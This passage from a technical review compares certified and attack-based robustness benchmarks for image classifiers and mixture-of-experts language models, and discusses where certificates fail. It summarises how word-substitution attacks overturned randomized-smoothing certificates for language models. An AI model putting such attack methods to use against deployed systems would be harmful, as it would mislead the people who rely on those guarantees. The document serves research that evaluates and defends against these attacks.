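Zhou and colleagues also report round-trip certified accuracy, which is much harder to achieve than ordinary certified accuracy. It is the share of clean images that the defence classifies correctly and for which it would certify the answer on both the image and every patched version of it. On ImageNet with 16-pixel patches, MRCert has an ordinary certified accuracy of 57.8% and a round-trip certified accuracy of 38.7%. With 32-pixel patches, the figures are 39.5% and 15.6%. To meet the round-trip condition, a defence must in effect resist two patches instead of one, much as a norm-based system needs a radius of 2ε instead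 of ε.

Even an answer with a round-trip certificate can be wrong. Zhou and colleagues warn that attackers can exploit images that a model already misclassifies, because the defence may then certify the wrong answer. They make this criticism of a rival method with a clean accuracy of 71.4%, but MRCert has the same weakness on the nearly 19% of clean ImageNet images that it misclassifies.

### Changing the norm

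An attacker can also avoid a certificate by making a kind of change that it does not cover. Cullen and colleagues point out that converting an L2 radius to L∞ divides it by the square root of the number of colour values in the image, which also limits randomized smoothing. On CIFAR-10, an L2 radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees only 2.3/255 in L∞, less than a third of the usual 8/255.

No better conversion is possible from the radius alone. If an attacker changes every colour value by slightly more than 2.3/255, the change has an L2 length above 0.5 and falls outside the certificate. Converting from L∞ to L2 loses even more, because an attacker with an L2 limit can concentrate the whole change in one colour value.

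| Certificate on CIFAR-10 | Guaranteed L2 radius | Guaranteed L∞ radius |
|---|---|---|
| L2, radius 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 |
| L2, radius 36/255 | 0.14 | 0.65/255 |
| L∞, radius 8/255 | 0.031 | 8/255 |

Mangal and colleagues track progress in certified training at an L2 radius of 36/255. An attacker who changes every colour value by one step on the scale from 0 to 255 exceeds that radius. The model may still give the right answer on such an image, since the table shows only what the certificates prove. But a user who is told that a model is "certified", but not the norm or radius, could easily assume it has far more protection.

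Certificates for norm-bounded changes are also unlikely to cover rotations or shifts of the image. They give no protection against backdoors, which an attacker plants during training, or against theft of the model. Cullen and colleagues want researchers to certify robustness to the changes that matter in a given application and to combine certificates for several kinds of change.

### Changes that alter the true label

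Every accuracy figure in these benchmarks depends on the assumption that the correct label stays the same throughout the permitted region. If a small change within that region can turn a 3 into a 5, a model that still outputs "3" is wrong, yet its certificate is valid and the benchmark counts it as a success.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for such changes on MNIST. Their program searched the training set for the digit closest to the original but from another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts. It then used the differences between the two to alter the original within a fixed limit. The team showed the altered digits to a group of people and counted a success if more than 70% of them agreed on a new label.

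At an L∞ radius of 0.3, the automated method changed people's labels for 21% of the digits, and handmade images did so for 26%. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. People did not change their labels for any unmodified digit. The attack aimed to change human labels, so it did not depend on any particular model.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a published model with 87% certified accuracy at radius 0.4. It agreed with people on 60% of the automated images and 12% of those made by hand, which is about what guessing would achieve. The certificates still held, because they guaranteed only that the model's answer would not change. If people's labels can change within that radius for 88% of digits, a model can be both constant and correct throughout the region for at most about 12% of them. On this evidence, a model can reach 87% certified accuracy at that radius only by wrongly keeping its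 answer for many digits when people's labels change.

A limit of 0.4 is extreme even for MNIST, where an attacker with a limit of 0.5 can erase the digit. But Tramèr and colleagues found that even models trained to resist L∞ changes below 0.1 were more vulnerable to label-changing attacks than undefended models. They attribute this to a mismatch between norms and human perception. In one of their ImageNet examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple takes an L2 change of 19, the same size as random noise that leaves the bird recognisable. A model whose prediction must stay the same under every change of that size would have to give the pineapple the same label as the goldfinch.

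Later work found that perturbations at the customary radius can change the correct label of a colour photograph. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained CIFAR-10 models of many sizes on synthetic data of varying amount and quality. Their best model reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at an L∞ radius of 8/255, three percentage points above the previous record. From formulas fitted to the results, they predicted that further scaling would raise accuracy only slowly, to a plateau near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time.

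Bartoldson and colleagues then showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model. From this small study, they estimated that human accuracy on attacked images would also level off near 90%, because about one image in ten was invalid, meaning it no longer fitted its original label. The attack had failed on 74% of the test set, so if people classify those images correctly, roughly two in five of the images that fooled the model must have been invalid. It probably matters that the attacked model was robust. They cite a 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues in which images made to fool a robust network also misled people more easily.

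Assuming a fixed label can make an attack-based benchmark understate robustness, because it counts an error when a model follows people to a new label. The same assumption can make certified accuracy overstate robustness, because a model gets credit for keeping a label that people would abandon. At 8/255, Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate implies that about a tenth of CIFAR-10 images cannot have a meaningful certificate. The true share may be higher, because AutoAttack is designed to fool a network and changed people's answers only by accident. A certified accuracy well above 90% at that radius would therefore suggest that some of the certificates cover changes that lead people to choose a different label.

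Mangal and colleagues build the assumption into their theorem, which requires images with different labels to be at least 2ε apart and the true label to stay constant within ε of each image. They cite evidence that standard datasets satisfy the first condition. But that evidence concerns distances between images in the dataset, and does not establish what people would see in images that lie between them.

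### Attacks that are easy to detect

Another objection to the customary radius is that it allows changes large enough to be noticed. In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) tested whether a simple detector could spot attacked images. A Fourier transform describes an image as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and adversarial changes alter the strengths of those patterns. The team trained standard classifiers to recognise these alterations, then measured how often an attack both fooled an undefended network and escaped detection.

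On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fooled the network on every image, but a detector given only the images caught them all. DeepFool and an attack by Carlini and Wagner, which look for the smallest change that works, also fooled the network every time, but about 53% and 43% of their images, respectively, escaped the detector. Larger images made AutoAttack easier to catch. On downscaled ImageNet photographs, the share of AutoAttack images that escaped the detector fell from 11% at 32 by 32 pixels to about 4% at 64 by 64, while DeepFool's share remained near one half.

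Lorenz and colleagues conclude that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong and that a benchmark based on it may discourage useful defences. If so, accuracy at that radius would understate a system's practical security, because a detector would stop many of the attacks the benchmark counts.

Their evidence is weaker than the detection rates suggest. Tiny changes can fool an undefended network, but AutoAttack does not try to keep its changes small within the allowed limit, so they may be larger than necessary. The detector also raised false alarms. Its reported score implies that it flagged about 8% of clean images, if the test contained equal numbers of clean and attacked ones. Above all, the team used standard attacks not designed to evade the detector, although adaptive attacks had already defeated ten earlier detectors.

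The objection also applies less to certificates than to attacks, because a proof of robustness at 8/255 covers every smaller change in the same norm, including those that a detector would miss.

### Proofs whose premises fail

The objections so far apply even if the certificates are true. A certificate can also be false if the deployed model or the verifier's calculations don't match the proof's assumptions.

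Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round the result of nearly every operation, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. In 64-bit arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. Across millions of operations, such differences can change which of two nearly equal scores is higher. To be safe, a verifier must round every bound in the cautious direction and allow for the arithmetic of the deployed model. Cullen and colleagues note that rounding in real software was also found to undermine mathematical guarantees in differential privacy, a method of protecting personal data with random noise. They suggest that certification researchers build shared code that outsiders can check, as differential privacy researchers do.

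Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) report much more frequent failures in certificates for language models in *CertMoE*. They studied mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of them. Changing the input can change which experts the router chooses. In two of the models they examined, changing the text sent more than half of the tokens to a different set of experts.

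The certificates came from two forms of randomized smoothing for text, RanMASK and SelfDenoise. Both hide randomly chosen words in many copies of a sentence and take a majority vote over the model's answers. The certified radius is the number of words an attacker may change. Wang and colleagues certified sentences from SST-2, a set of film-review excerpts labelled positive or negative, and ran three standard attacks within each certified radius. In one case, changing "it is like a poem" to "it is like a anthology" overturned a RanMASK certificate.

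They also tested their own method, CertMoE, which issues a certificate only after proving that the router will stay within a limited pool of experts, and then that the answer is stable when the model uses only that pool. Each row below covers 100 sentences.

| Model and smoothing method | Certificates issued | Broken by attack | Issued with CertMoE added | Broken by attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
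| Qwen1.5-MoE, RanMASK | 94 | 33% | 64 | 6% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, SelfDenoise | 96 | 39% | 42 | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, RanMASK | 89 | 39% | 44 | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, SelfDenoise | 86 | 39% | 22 | 0% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE, RanMASK | 94 | 36% | 38 | 0% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE, SelfDenoise | 90 | 36% | 31 | 0% |

The procedure allowed a 10% chance of error for each certificate, so some failures were expected. Rates of 33% to 39% are far higher, and they are minimum estimates because the attacks did not try every permitted change. On AGNews, a dataset of news stories on four topics, the original methods' rates were lower, between 8% and 30%.

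Wang and colleagues blame the changing routes, arguing that existing methods assume a fixed computation. This explanation is doubtful for randomized smoothing, because a mixture-of-experts model still maps each text to an answer, and the voting argument relies only on those answers, whatever route the text takes through the model.

The amount of masking offers another explanation. The experiments masked only 20% of the words, so a word the attacker changes stays visible in about 80% of the copies. If it altered the model's answer in all of those, it would overturn the vote. Voting alone therefore cannot justify a certificate for even one changed word. The proof also needs a limit on how the model answers when a changed word is visible, which Wang and colleagues estimate by sampling, as earlier work did. If the samples don't include the words an attacker would choose, the estimate may be too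 low. This weakness would also affect ordinary language models, but Wang and colleagues tested none for comparison.

Wang and colleagues' test of different pool sizes also suggests that routing is only part of the problem. With Qwen and RanMASK, attacks broke 6% of certificates when the pool contained a fifth of the experts, but between 41% and 48% when it was larger. Without CertMoE, they broke 33%. A sound proof should keep the error rate within its stated limit for any pool size, because the second check has to cover whatever the pool contains. The researchers say that larger pools weaken the constraint on routing. CertMoE may also do better partly because it issues far fewer certificates, if the ones it withholds are the easiest to break.

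The experiment shows that attacking certified regions can catch false certificates and takes little effort. If attacks succeed there more often than the stated chance of error allows, the proof, the code or an assumption is wrong.

### Norm-bounded robustness as a minimum

Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers need not keep their changes within a norm bound. They describe the usual threat model as too weak, because it restricts attackers artificially, and also as too strong, because it gives them complete control over every pixel. They still defend robustness under this threat model as a minimal requirement for security-critical uses, one that a model can meet without being secure. A model is not ready for such uses if changes that people cannot see can alter its answer, whatever else it can withstand.

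They also argue that there is no formal definition of "looks the same to a person" to replace the norm. A second neural network could judge whether two images look alike, but an attacker might fool both networks at once, and a certificate based on the second network would then be worthless. Tramèr and colleagues, who criticise norms, reach a similar conclusion. They prove that finding a distance measure that always agrees with people about class is as hard as the classification task, because anyone with such a measure could classify a new image by finding the nearest labelled example.

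Norms can also help with changes that are not norm-bounded. A rotated image may differ greatly from the original pixel by pixel, but a verifier can limit the angle and apply similar methods. Mangal and colleagues cite findings that training for norm-bounded robustness sometimes improves resistance to other changes.

Cullen and colleagues agree that partial protection is better than none, but they worry that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other defences. This prediction is plausible, though they offer no measurements of how users respond to certificates and call for such studies themselves. If they are right, the remedy is mainly for developers to describe certificates more modestly, since the proofs would not need to change.

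The argument that norm-bounded robustness is a minimum requirement holds only at radii small enough to preserve the true label. At a radius of 0.4 on MNIST, a model that passes the test for most digits has to keep its prediction the same under changes that should alter it. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the requirement seems reasonable for about nine in ten images. Perturbations within an L2 radius of 36/255 are unlikely to change the true label, but passing at that radius is weak evidence of security.

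Most of these objections limit what a user can infer about a deployed system, but they do not invalidate a comparison between two defences certified in the same norm, at the same radius and on the same images. Label changes and false certificates are more serious for a ranking. A defence could rank higher because it ignores changes that people would notice, or because its verifier issued certificates that an attack could break.

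## Certified accuracy or accuracy under attack

Anyone who ranks defences by accuracy has to choose between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy, which is established by proof. If the proofs are sound, no later attack can reduce a certified accuracy. However, verifiers can prove very little about the kind of model that resists attacks best, while evaluators can measure accuracy under attack for almost any model.

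An adversarial example is also easier to check than a certificate. Anyone can measure its distance from the original image and run the model on it, but a certificate is only as reliable as the program that computed it. Brau and colleagues describe errors that Tobler and colleagues found in the reference code for GloRo, a method of training Lipschitz networks. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although a larger share had adversarial examples within that distance. The power method, a common way to estimate a layer's Lipschitz constant, is another risk because it approaches the true value from below. If it stops at 0.9 when the true constant is 1, every certified radius is 11% too large.

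### The highest scores

On CIFAR-10 at an L∞ radius of 8/255, the highest adversarial accuracy is 74%, which Bartoldson and colleagues reported in 2024 and Brau and colleagues still described as the state of the art in 2026. Training the model used 300 million computer-generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

Certified scores at the same radius are about half as high. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) compared the leading methods of certified training, which trains a model so that a verifier can prove its predictions stable. Their best model had a certified accuracy of 35.41%, just below the 35.44% that De Palma and colleagues reported for the same method in 2024. Both figures come from deterministic proofs. For randomized smoothing, whose certificates are probabilistic, the best result they quote is 14.57%, from a 2024 paper by Lyu and colleagues.

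Certified accuracy is much higher at smaller radii. At 2/255, the best certified accuracy in CTBENCH is 64.41%, compared with 51.98% for smoothing. The best result at that radius in Li and colleagues' earlier benchmark was 51%.

CTBENCH covers only L∞-bounded perturbations because, according to Mao and colleagues, no scalable deterministic method of certified training exists for other norms. But the Lipschitz networks that Brau and colleagues survey give deterministic L2 certificates, and the largest have more than a billion parameters. Training on generated images has raised the certified accuracy of such networks by up to eight percentage points.

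The largest images in CTBENCH are the 64-by-64-pixel photographs of TinyImageNet. At an L∞ radius of 1/255, a quarter of the one RobustBench uses for ImageNet, the best certified accuracy is 27.73% and the best adversarial accuracy is 33.16%. Cohen and colleagues' 49% on full-size ImageNet photographs is not comparable with these figures because it is for an L2 radius of 0.5. It also dates from 2019, so it does not indicate the current record.

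### Two rankings of the same networks

Mao and colleagues trained the same seven-layer network with eight methods. PGD training and EDAC, a newer method with an extra gradient step, are forms of adversarial training. The other six are forms of certified training:

- IBP passes ranges of values through the network and trains on the worst loss they allow.
- CROWN-IBP tightens those ranges with straight-line bounds.
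- SABR attacks the image first, then applies IBP only to a small box around the result.
- TAPS uses IBP for the first part of the network and PGD for the rest, so that IBP's overestimate and PGD's underestimate of the loss partly cancel.
- STAPS combines SABR with TAPS.
- MTL-IBP trains on a weighted average of the PGD and IBP losses.

The last four train on approximations that may be lower than the true worst-case loss. This doesn't invalidate the certificates, because a separate verifier checks the finished network. Mao and colleagues used MN-BAB, a branch-and-bound verifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. These are their results on MNIST at an L∞ radius of 0.1:

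| Training method | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.47% | 98.97% | about 0% |
| EDAC | 99.58% | 98.95% | about 0% |
| TAPS | 99.16% | 98.58% | 98.52% |
| STAPS | 99.11% | 98.50% | 98.47% |
| SABR | 99.08% | 98.47% | 98.40% |
| MTL-IBP | 99.18% | 98.44% | 98.37% |
| IBP | 98.87% | 98.27% | 98.26% |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.94% | 98.23% | 98.21% |

PGD training and EDAC rank highest by adversarial accuracy but lowest by certified accuracy, where TAPS ranks first. The six certified methods rank in the same order under both metrics. This is also true on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, and where their order changes, most of the scores involved are within half a percentage point of one another. The choice of metric therefore matters mainly when a benchmark compares certified training with adversarial training.

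For TAPS, the attacks and the verifier leave only 6 of the 10,000 test images undecided. EDAC's adversarial accuracy is higher than TAPS's by 37 images, so EDAC could be less robust only if the attacks missed errors on more than 37 of its images. Mao and colleagues attacked it with AutoAttack, which seldom misses that many on adversarially trained models, so EDAC is probably slightly more robust than TAPS. Ranking by certified accuracy would still put EDAC below TAPS, by nearly 100 percentage points.

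The entries of "about 0%" are also less precise than they look. MN-BAB certified none of the first 10 images within the time limit, and Mao and colleagues stopped there because the full test set could have taken 116 days. Even if those images were typical, 0 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate as high as 26%.

### Weak proofs and weaker models

In CTBENCH, the difference between the best adversarial and certified scores has two parts. The table compares EDAC with the model that has the highest certified accuracy in each test. The "model gap" is the difference between their adversarial accuracies. The "undecided" column is the certified model's adversarial accuracy minus its certified accuracy, which is the share of images that the attacks could not break and the verifier could not certify.

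| Test | EDAC, adversarial | Best certified model, adversarial | Same model, certified | Model gap | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.95% | 98.58% (TAPS) | 98.52% | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.02% | 94.66% (TAPS) | 93.95% | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 72.42% | 67.69% (MTL-IBP) | 64.41% | 4.73 | 3.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 42.48% | 36.02% (MTL-IBP) | 35.41% | 6.46 | 0.61 |
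| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 33.16% | 28.49% (MTL-IBP) | 27.73% | 4.67 | 0.76 |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, weak proofs account for at most 0.61 of the 7.07 points between the two scores. The rest arises because the certified model is easier to attack. At 2/255, weak proofs could account for up to two fifths of the difference.

The gap between the 74% record and 35.41% is much larger, at nearly 39 points. About 31.5 of those points separate the record from EDAC, which used a much smaller network and no generated images, so they reflect scale rather than any difference between proofs and attacks. Certified training might gain from scale too, but larger networks are much harder to verify.

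This calculation understates how much weak proofs matter, because designers accept a weaker model to get one a verifier can handle. On the EDAC network itself, undecided images make up almost all of the 42-point gap between adversarial and certified accuracy. Certified training nearly eliminates the undecided images, but it also lowers the network's accuracy under attack.

### What certified training does to a network

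Mao and colleagues looked for signs of how this happens in their networks, partly by measuring propagation tightness, which compares the exact range of a network's outputs with the range that IBP calculates. A value near 1 means that IBP is almost exact, which requires strong constraints on the network's weights. At small radii, the models with the best certified accuracy had values near 0. At large radii, all the certified models had much higher values, and loosening the constraints sometimes lowered certified accuracy. This fits the small undecided share at 8/255, where the networks are easy to verify but heavily constrained.

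Mao and colleagues also measured the share of neurons that are active on an unmodified image. In an ordinarily trained network, 43% of neurons are active on MNIST and 36% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST at radius 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP switch off more neurons than IBP and still achieve higher accuracy, so inactive neurons do not always indicate wasted capacity. At the larger MNIST radius, TAPS, MTL-IBP and EDAC all keep more neurons active than they do at 0.1. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training also keeps more neurons active at the larger radius, but none of the certified methods do. Mao and colleagues consider this an unsolved weakness of certified training.

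Another measure, loss fragmentation, counts the ReLU units that switch between on and off within the permitted region. Each switch adds a kink to the loss, which makes the gradient harder for an attack to follow and gives a branch-and-bound verifier more cases to check. Mao and colleagues estimated the number of switching units by adding random noise to each image 50 times. On MNIST at 0.1, the IBP network had about a third as many as the EDAC network. Certified training thus makes both attacks and proofs more reliable, so an evaluator has more reason to trust an attack's result on a certified model than on an adversarially trained one.

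The certified models also tend to fail on the same images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the verifier could not certify 5,206 of the 10,000 test images for any of the six methods, and it certified 2,268 for all six. If the failures had been independent, about 766 images would have failed for every method and 18 would have passed for every method. Some overlap is expected, because some images are hard for any classifier, but it leaves only about a quarter of the test images to distinguish the six methods in a benchmark.

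### Gains that shrink when baselines improve

A stronger attack cannot invalidate a certified score, but a claim that one training method beats another can still be wrong. Mao and colleagues found that papers often compared a new method with scores copied from older papers that had used different verifiers, different training schedules or poorly chosen settings. Several implementations also mishandled batch normalisation, a layer that rescales values using averages over a group of images.

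They corrected these problems and tuned every method. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the certified accuracy of IBP, the oldest of the six, rose from 93.10% to 93.80%. Most of the improvement came from tuning, since the corrected code with the old settings gave 93.18%. Tuning also raised the best result for a newer method from the published 93.62% to 93.95%.

Mao and colleagues express the newer methods' advantage as the extra error that IBP makes, relative to the best method's error. It fell from 8.15% to 2.48%:

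(100 − 93.10) / (100 − 93.62) − 1 = 8.15%

(100 − 93.80) / (100 − 93.95) − 1 = 2.48%

The advantage fell from 52 test images to 15. Over three training runs with different random seeds, IBP averaged 93.82% and TAPS 93.90%, with standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.11 points, so the 0.08-point difference could easily be due to chance.

The newer methods do have a clear advantage at small radii on harder images. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP led IBP by 8.4 points in CTBENCH, down from 10.4 in the original papers but still far more than the variation between runs. Mao and colleagues suspect that comparisons of randomized smoothing methods have similar inconsistencies, and they call for an equivalent benchmark.

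### One network, several verifiers

Mao and colleagues measured how much certified accuracy depends on the verifier by applying three of them to their CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255:

| Training method | IBP verifier | CROWN-IBP verifier | MN-BAB | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% | 57.28% |
| TAPS | 28.22% | 50.14% | 61.27% | 62.62% |
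| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% | 65.56% |
| STAPS | 0.72% | 30.92% | 64.21% | 66.09% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% | 67.69% |

The fast IBP verifier ranks the six networks in the opposite order to MN-BAB. The ranking by adversarial accuracy matches MN-BAB's, so a benchmark that used only IBP would have put the most robust network last.

The best verifiers agree much more closely. MN-BAB and OVAL, another branch-and-bound verifier, gave different results for only 15 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 and 9 at 8/255. A benchmark that requires a verifier of this quality can therefore compare networks trained for certification fairly, but verification is slow. Certifying the MTL-IBP network at 2/255 took about three days on one graphics card, compared with ten hours to train it. Even MN-BAB was ineffective on adversarially trained networks.

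Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, show the same dependence in a small MNIST network with one hidden layer of 500 units. At an L∞ radius of 0.1, a method based on linear programming, which replaces each ReLU unit with linear constraints, certified 42% of images. A method based on semidefinite programming, which also constrains the products of the units' values, certified 88%. PGD fooled the network on 10%, so the network's robust accuracy on those images was between 88% and 90%. Taken alone, the 42% figure would understate that accuracy by more than half.

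Semidefinite programming, the more precise method, took about five and a half hours per image. Maleki and colleagues therefore run the faster method, linear programming, first and pass on only the images it fails to certify. Since one valid proof is enough to certify an image, the combined score is at least as high as the better method's. It can be higher in practice, because semidefinite programming sometimes fails to reach a solution. At radius 0.25, linear programming certified 14% of images and semidefinite programming 22%, but together they certified 36%. The two methods had no certified images in common, even though semidefinite programming is meant to be tighter.

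These experiments provide limited evidence. Every percentage is an even number, which suggests a test of about 50 images. The semidefinite results for a second network are identical to those for the first at every radius, including average running times to a hundredth of a minute, so the second set is probably a mistake. The contrast between 42% and 88% comes from the first network and agrees with CTBENCH's larger experiment.

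### Testing the attack

A benchmark based on adversarial accuracy needs some way to tell a robust model from a weak attack. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, devised a test that plants adversarial examples in the model and checks whether the attack finds them. For each test image, it works as follows:

1. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last.
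2. Generate random changes to the image, some well inside the permitted radius and others exactly at the limit.
3. Train a new final layer to put the inner points, including the original image, in one class and the points at the limit in another. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on the modified network. Every point at the limit is now an adversarial example, so a good attack should find at least one.
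5. Try about as many random changes as the attack tried. If random search does nearly as well, the test was too easy.

The attack's score is the share of images on which it succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require a score of at least 0.95. They applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences that stronger attacks could break, and it flagged 11 of those evaluations.

Two of those 11 defences had not been known to be weak. One, by Sarkar and colleagues, had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%, but the attack used to evaluate it scored only 0.04. The evaluators had left batch normalisation in training mode, so the network changed during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and increased the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 1.0 and reduced the defence's accuracy to at most 1%. The other defence used a detector to reject suspicious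 images, and its original evaluation used an attack that ignored the detector. An attack that targeted both the classifier and the detector cut the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

An attack can pass the test and still give the wrong result. In one faulty evaluation, the attack pushed images away from the model's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test could not reveal this error, because the modified network classifies every original image correctly. In the other case that passed, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy to expose a weak attack.

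Attacks can also fail the test and still break the defence, as four of the improved attacks did. A low score shows that an attack may be missing errors, but not how many. All 13 original evaluations were faulty, so the result of 11 out of 13 measures only how often the test detects bad evaluations. The improved attacks give only a rough idea of how often it rejects adequate ones. A benchmark would also need to publish the random-search score, because evaluators can adjust the test's difficulty. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack succeeds.

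An evaluator could also run a new attack on networks with tight certificates to see how close it comes to the proven limit. On the TAPS network for MNIST at 0.1, for example, the verifier's proofs show that the attacks missed errors on at most 6 of 10,000 images. An attack that succeeds on such networks might still fail on an adversarially trained network, whose loss is more fragmented.

Some researchers look for warning signs in the path an attack takes. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of a 20-step PGD attack on a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images. Durgule compared one ordinarily trained model with two adversarially trained ones, using 3,000 correctly classified images for each. The two adversarially trained models differed substantially in adversarial accuracy, but their average loss curves and the consistency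 of their gradients from one step to the next were similar. A smooth attack path is therefore poor evidence that a model is robust.

The number of steps before the model's first error separated the models better. This is partly true by definition, because if an image causes no error within 20 steps, the model has withstood the attack on that image. The count also depends on the step size, which Durgule set to a quarter of the radius, so a colour value can cross the whole permitted range in eight steps. The study covers one small architecture and tests how to interpret an attack's path, not whether the attack is strong enough.

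### Reporting both as an interval

Robust accuracy lies somewhere between certified and adversarial accuracy, so a benchmark could report both. Maleki and colleagues present them as the ends of an interval and aim to narrow it. Evaluators can combine verifiers image by image, just as they combine attacks:

(images with a correct prediction and at least one valid proof) / N ≤ robust accuracy ≤ 1 − (images misclassified or broken by at least one attack) / N

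The lower bound from certification and the upper bound from attacks sometimes coincide. At radius 0.15, Maleki and colleagues' slow verifier certified 84% of images for their first network and PGD broke the other 16%, so the network's robust accuracy on those images is exactly 84%. Combining verifiers is risky because a single faulty one can raise the lower bound above the true value. Attacking the certified images can catch some of these errors.

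One network is certainly more robust than another on a given test set if its certified accuracy is higher than the other's adversarial accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this rule places MTL-IBP, STAPS and SABR above TAPS, TAPS above CROWN-IBP, and CROWN-IBP above IBP. It cannot rank the top three against each other because the intervals between their certified and adversarial accuracies overlap. EDAC's interval runs from about 0% to 72.42%, so the rule cannot rank it against any of the others.

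The intervals don't include sampling error. MTL-IBP's interval at 8/255 runs from 35.41% to 36.02%, but with 10,000 test images, each figure has a 95% margin of error of about 0.9 points as an estimate of accuracy on new images. The intervals also describe particular trained networks, and another training run with the same method might produce a different order.

A leaderboard open to every kind of defence still needs one figure to sort by, and adversarial accuracy is the better choice. Certified accuracy would rank EDAC level with an undefended network, because both score about zero, although attacks succeed on every CIFAR-10 image at 8/255 against the undefended network and on 58% against EDAC. The drawback of adversarial accuracy is that a defence may rank too high until someone finds a better attack. A leaderboard restricted to certified defences can sort by certified accuracy, as long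 as it either fixes the verifier and the time limit or accepts any valid proof. In both cases, the other end of the interval is worth publishing, because the interval's width shows how much of the claimed robustness is unproved and how far better attacks or proofs could move the score.

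## Whether a finer metric can replace accuracy

Since 2020, researchers have often ranked training methods for randomized smoothing by a finer metric than accuracy, the average certified radius (ACR), which is the mean of the certified radii over a test set. At ICML in 2025, Sun and colleagues argued that the field should abandon ACR, and showed that a training method can raise it by concentrating on images the model already handles well.

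### An average with no radius to choose

Smoothing gives each image its own certified radius, which depends on p_A, the probability that the base classifier gives its most common answer on a noisy copy. An evaluator can therefore score how far each certificate reaches instead of checking whether it reaches a fixed distance. For T test images,

ACR = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T) / T

where Rᵢ is the certified radius of image i, or 0 if the model's answer is wrong.

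ACR is appealing because it does not require choosing a radius. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of images whose certified radius is at least r. ACR is the mean of these radii, and because a radius is never negative, the mean equals the area under the whole curve of certified accuracy against radius. For one CIFAR-10 network smoothed at σ = 0.5, Sun and colleagues list certified accuracy at eight radii from 0 to 1.75. Joining those points with straight lines gives an area of 0.56, the same as the ACR they report.

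Sun and colleagues trace the use of ACR to *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020), which presents a method for training a network by directly increasing its certified radii. Zhai and colleagues describe their ultimate goal as a model that is robust at a fixed radius with high probability, which is what certified accuracy measures. Their loss function stops rewarding further increases in an image's radius once it exceeds the target by a set margin, but ACR, which they used to compare the finished models, still rises with those increases.

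ACR soon became the basis for claims of progress. Sun and colleagues surveyed papers on smoothing at four leading conferences from 2020 to 2024 and found ten that customised the model and claimed state-of-the-art results. Eight reported ACR, and seven based their claim on it alone, meaning that their certified accuracy was not higher at every radius.

### The score of a constant classifier

A classifier that ignores the image and always gives the same label can have an ACR above any target, as Sun and colleagues prove. With K classes, the most common one contains at least 1/K of the test images. The constant classifier is right on those images, and all N of its votes agree. The evaluator can then conclude with confidence 1 − α that p_A is at least α^(1/N), because any smaller p_A would produce N matching votes with probability below α. The ACR is therefore at least

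(σ / K) · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N))

which grows without limit as N increases.

However, the constant classifier's ACR grows very slowly with the number of votes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, it is only 0.19 at σ = 0.5 with the usual 100,000 votes. The classifier would need more than 10⁵² votes per image to reach 0.76, the best value Sun and colleagues report at that σ.

Raising σ increases a constant classifier's ACR much faster than the theorem's method does. Noise has no effect on a constant classifier, so its certified radii grow in proportion to σ. At σ = 2, its ACR on CIFAR-10 is 0.76 with the usual number of votes. Papers normally compare methods at the same σ, which prevents this, but someone still has to choose that σ.

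Sun and colleagues also use a small example to show that the number of votes can change a ranking. In it, the dataset has two equally common classes, σ is 1 and α is 0.001. One model always predicts the same class, so it is right on half the images. The other is right on every image, with a p_A of 0.9.

| Votes per image | ACR of the constant classifier | ACR of the model with p_A = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
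| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

With 50 unanimous votes, the lower bound on the constant classifier's p_A is 0.001^(1/50), or 0.871. Since Φ⁻¹(0.871) is 1.13, half the images have a radius of 1.13 and the other half have 0, so the average radius is 0.565.

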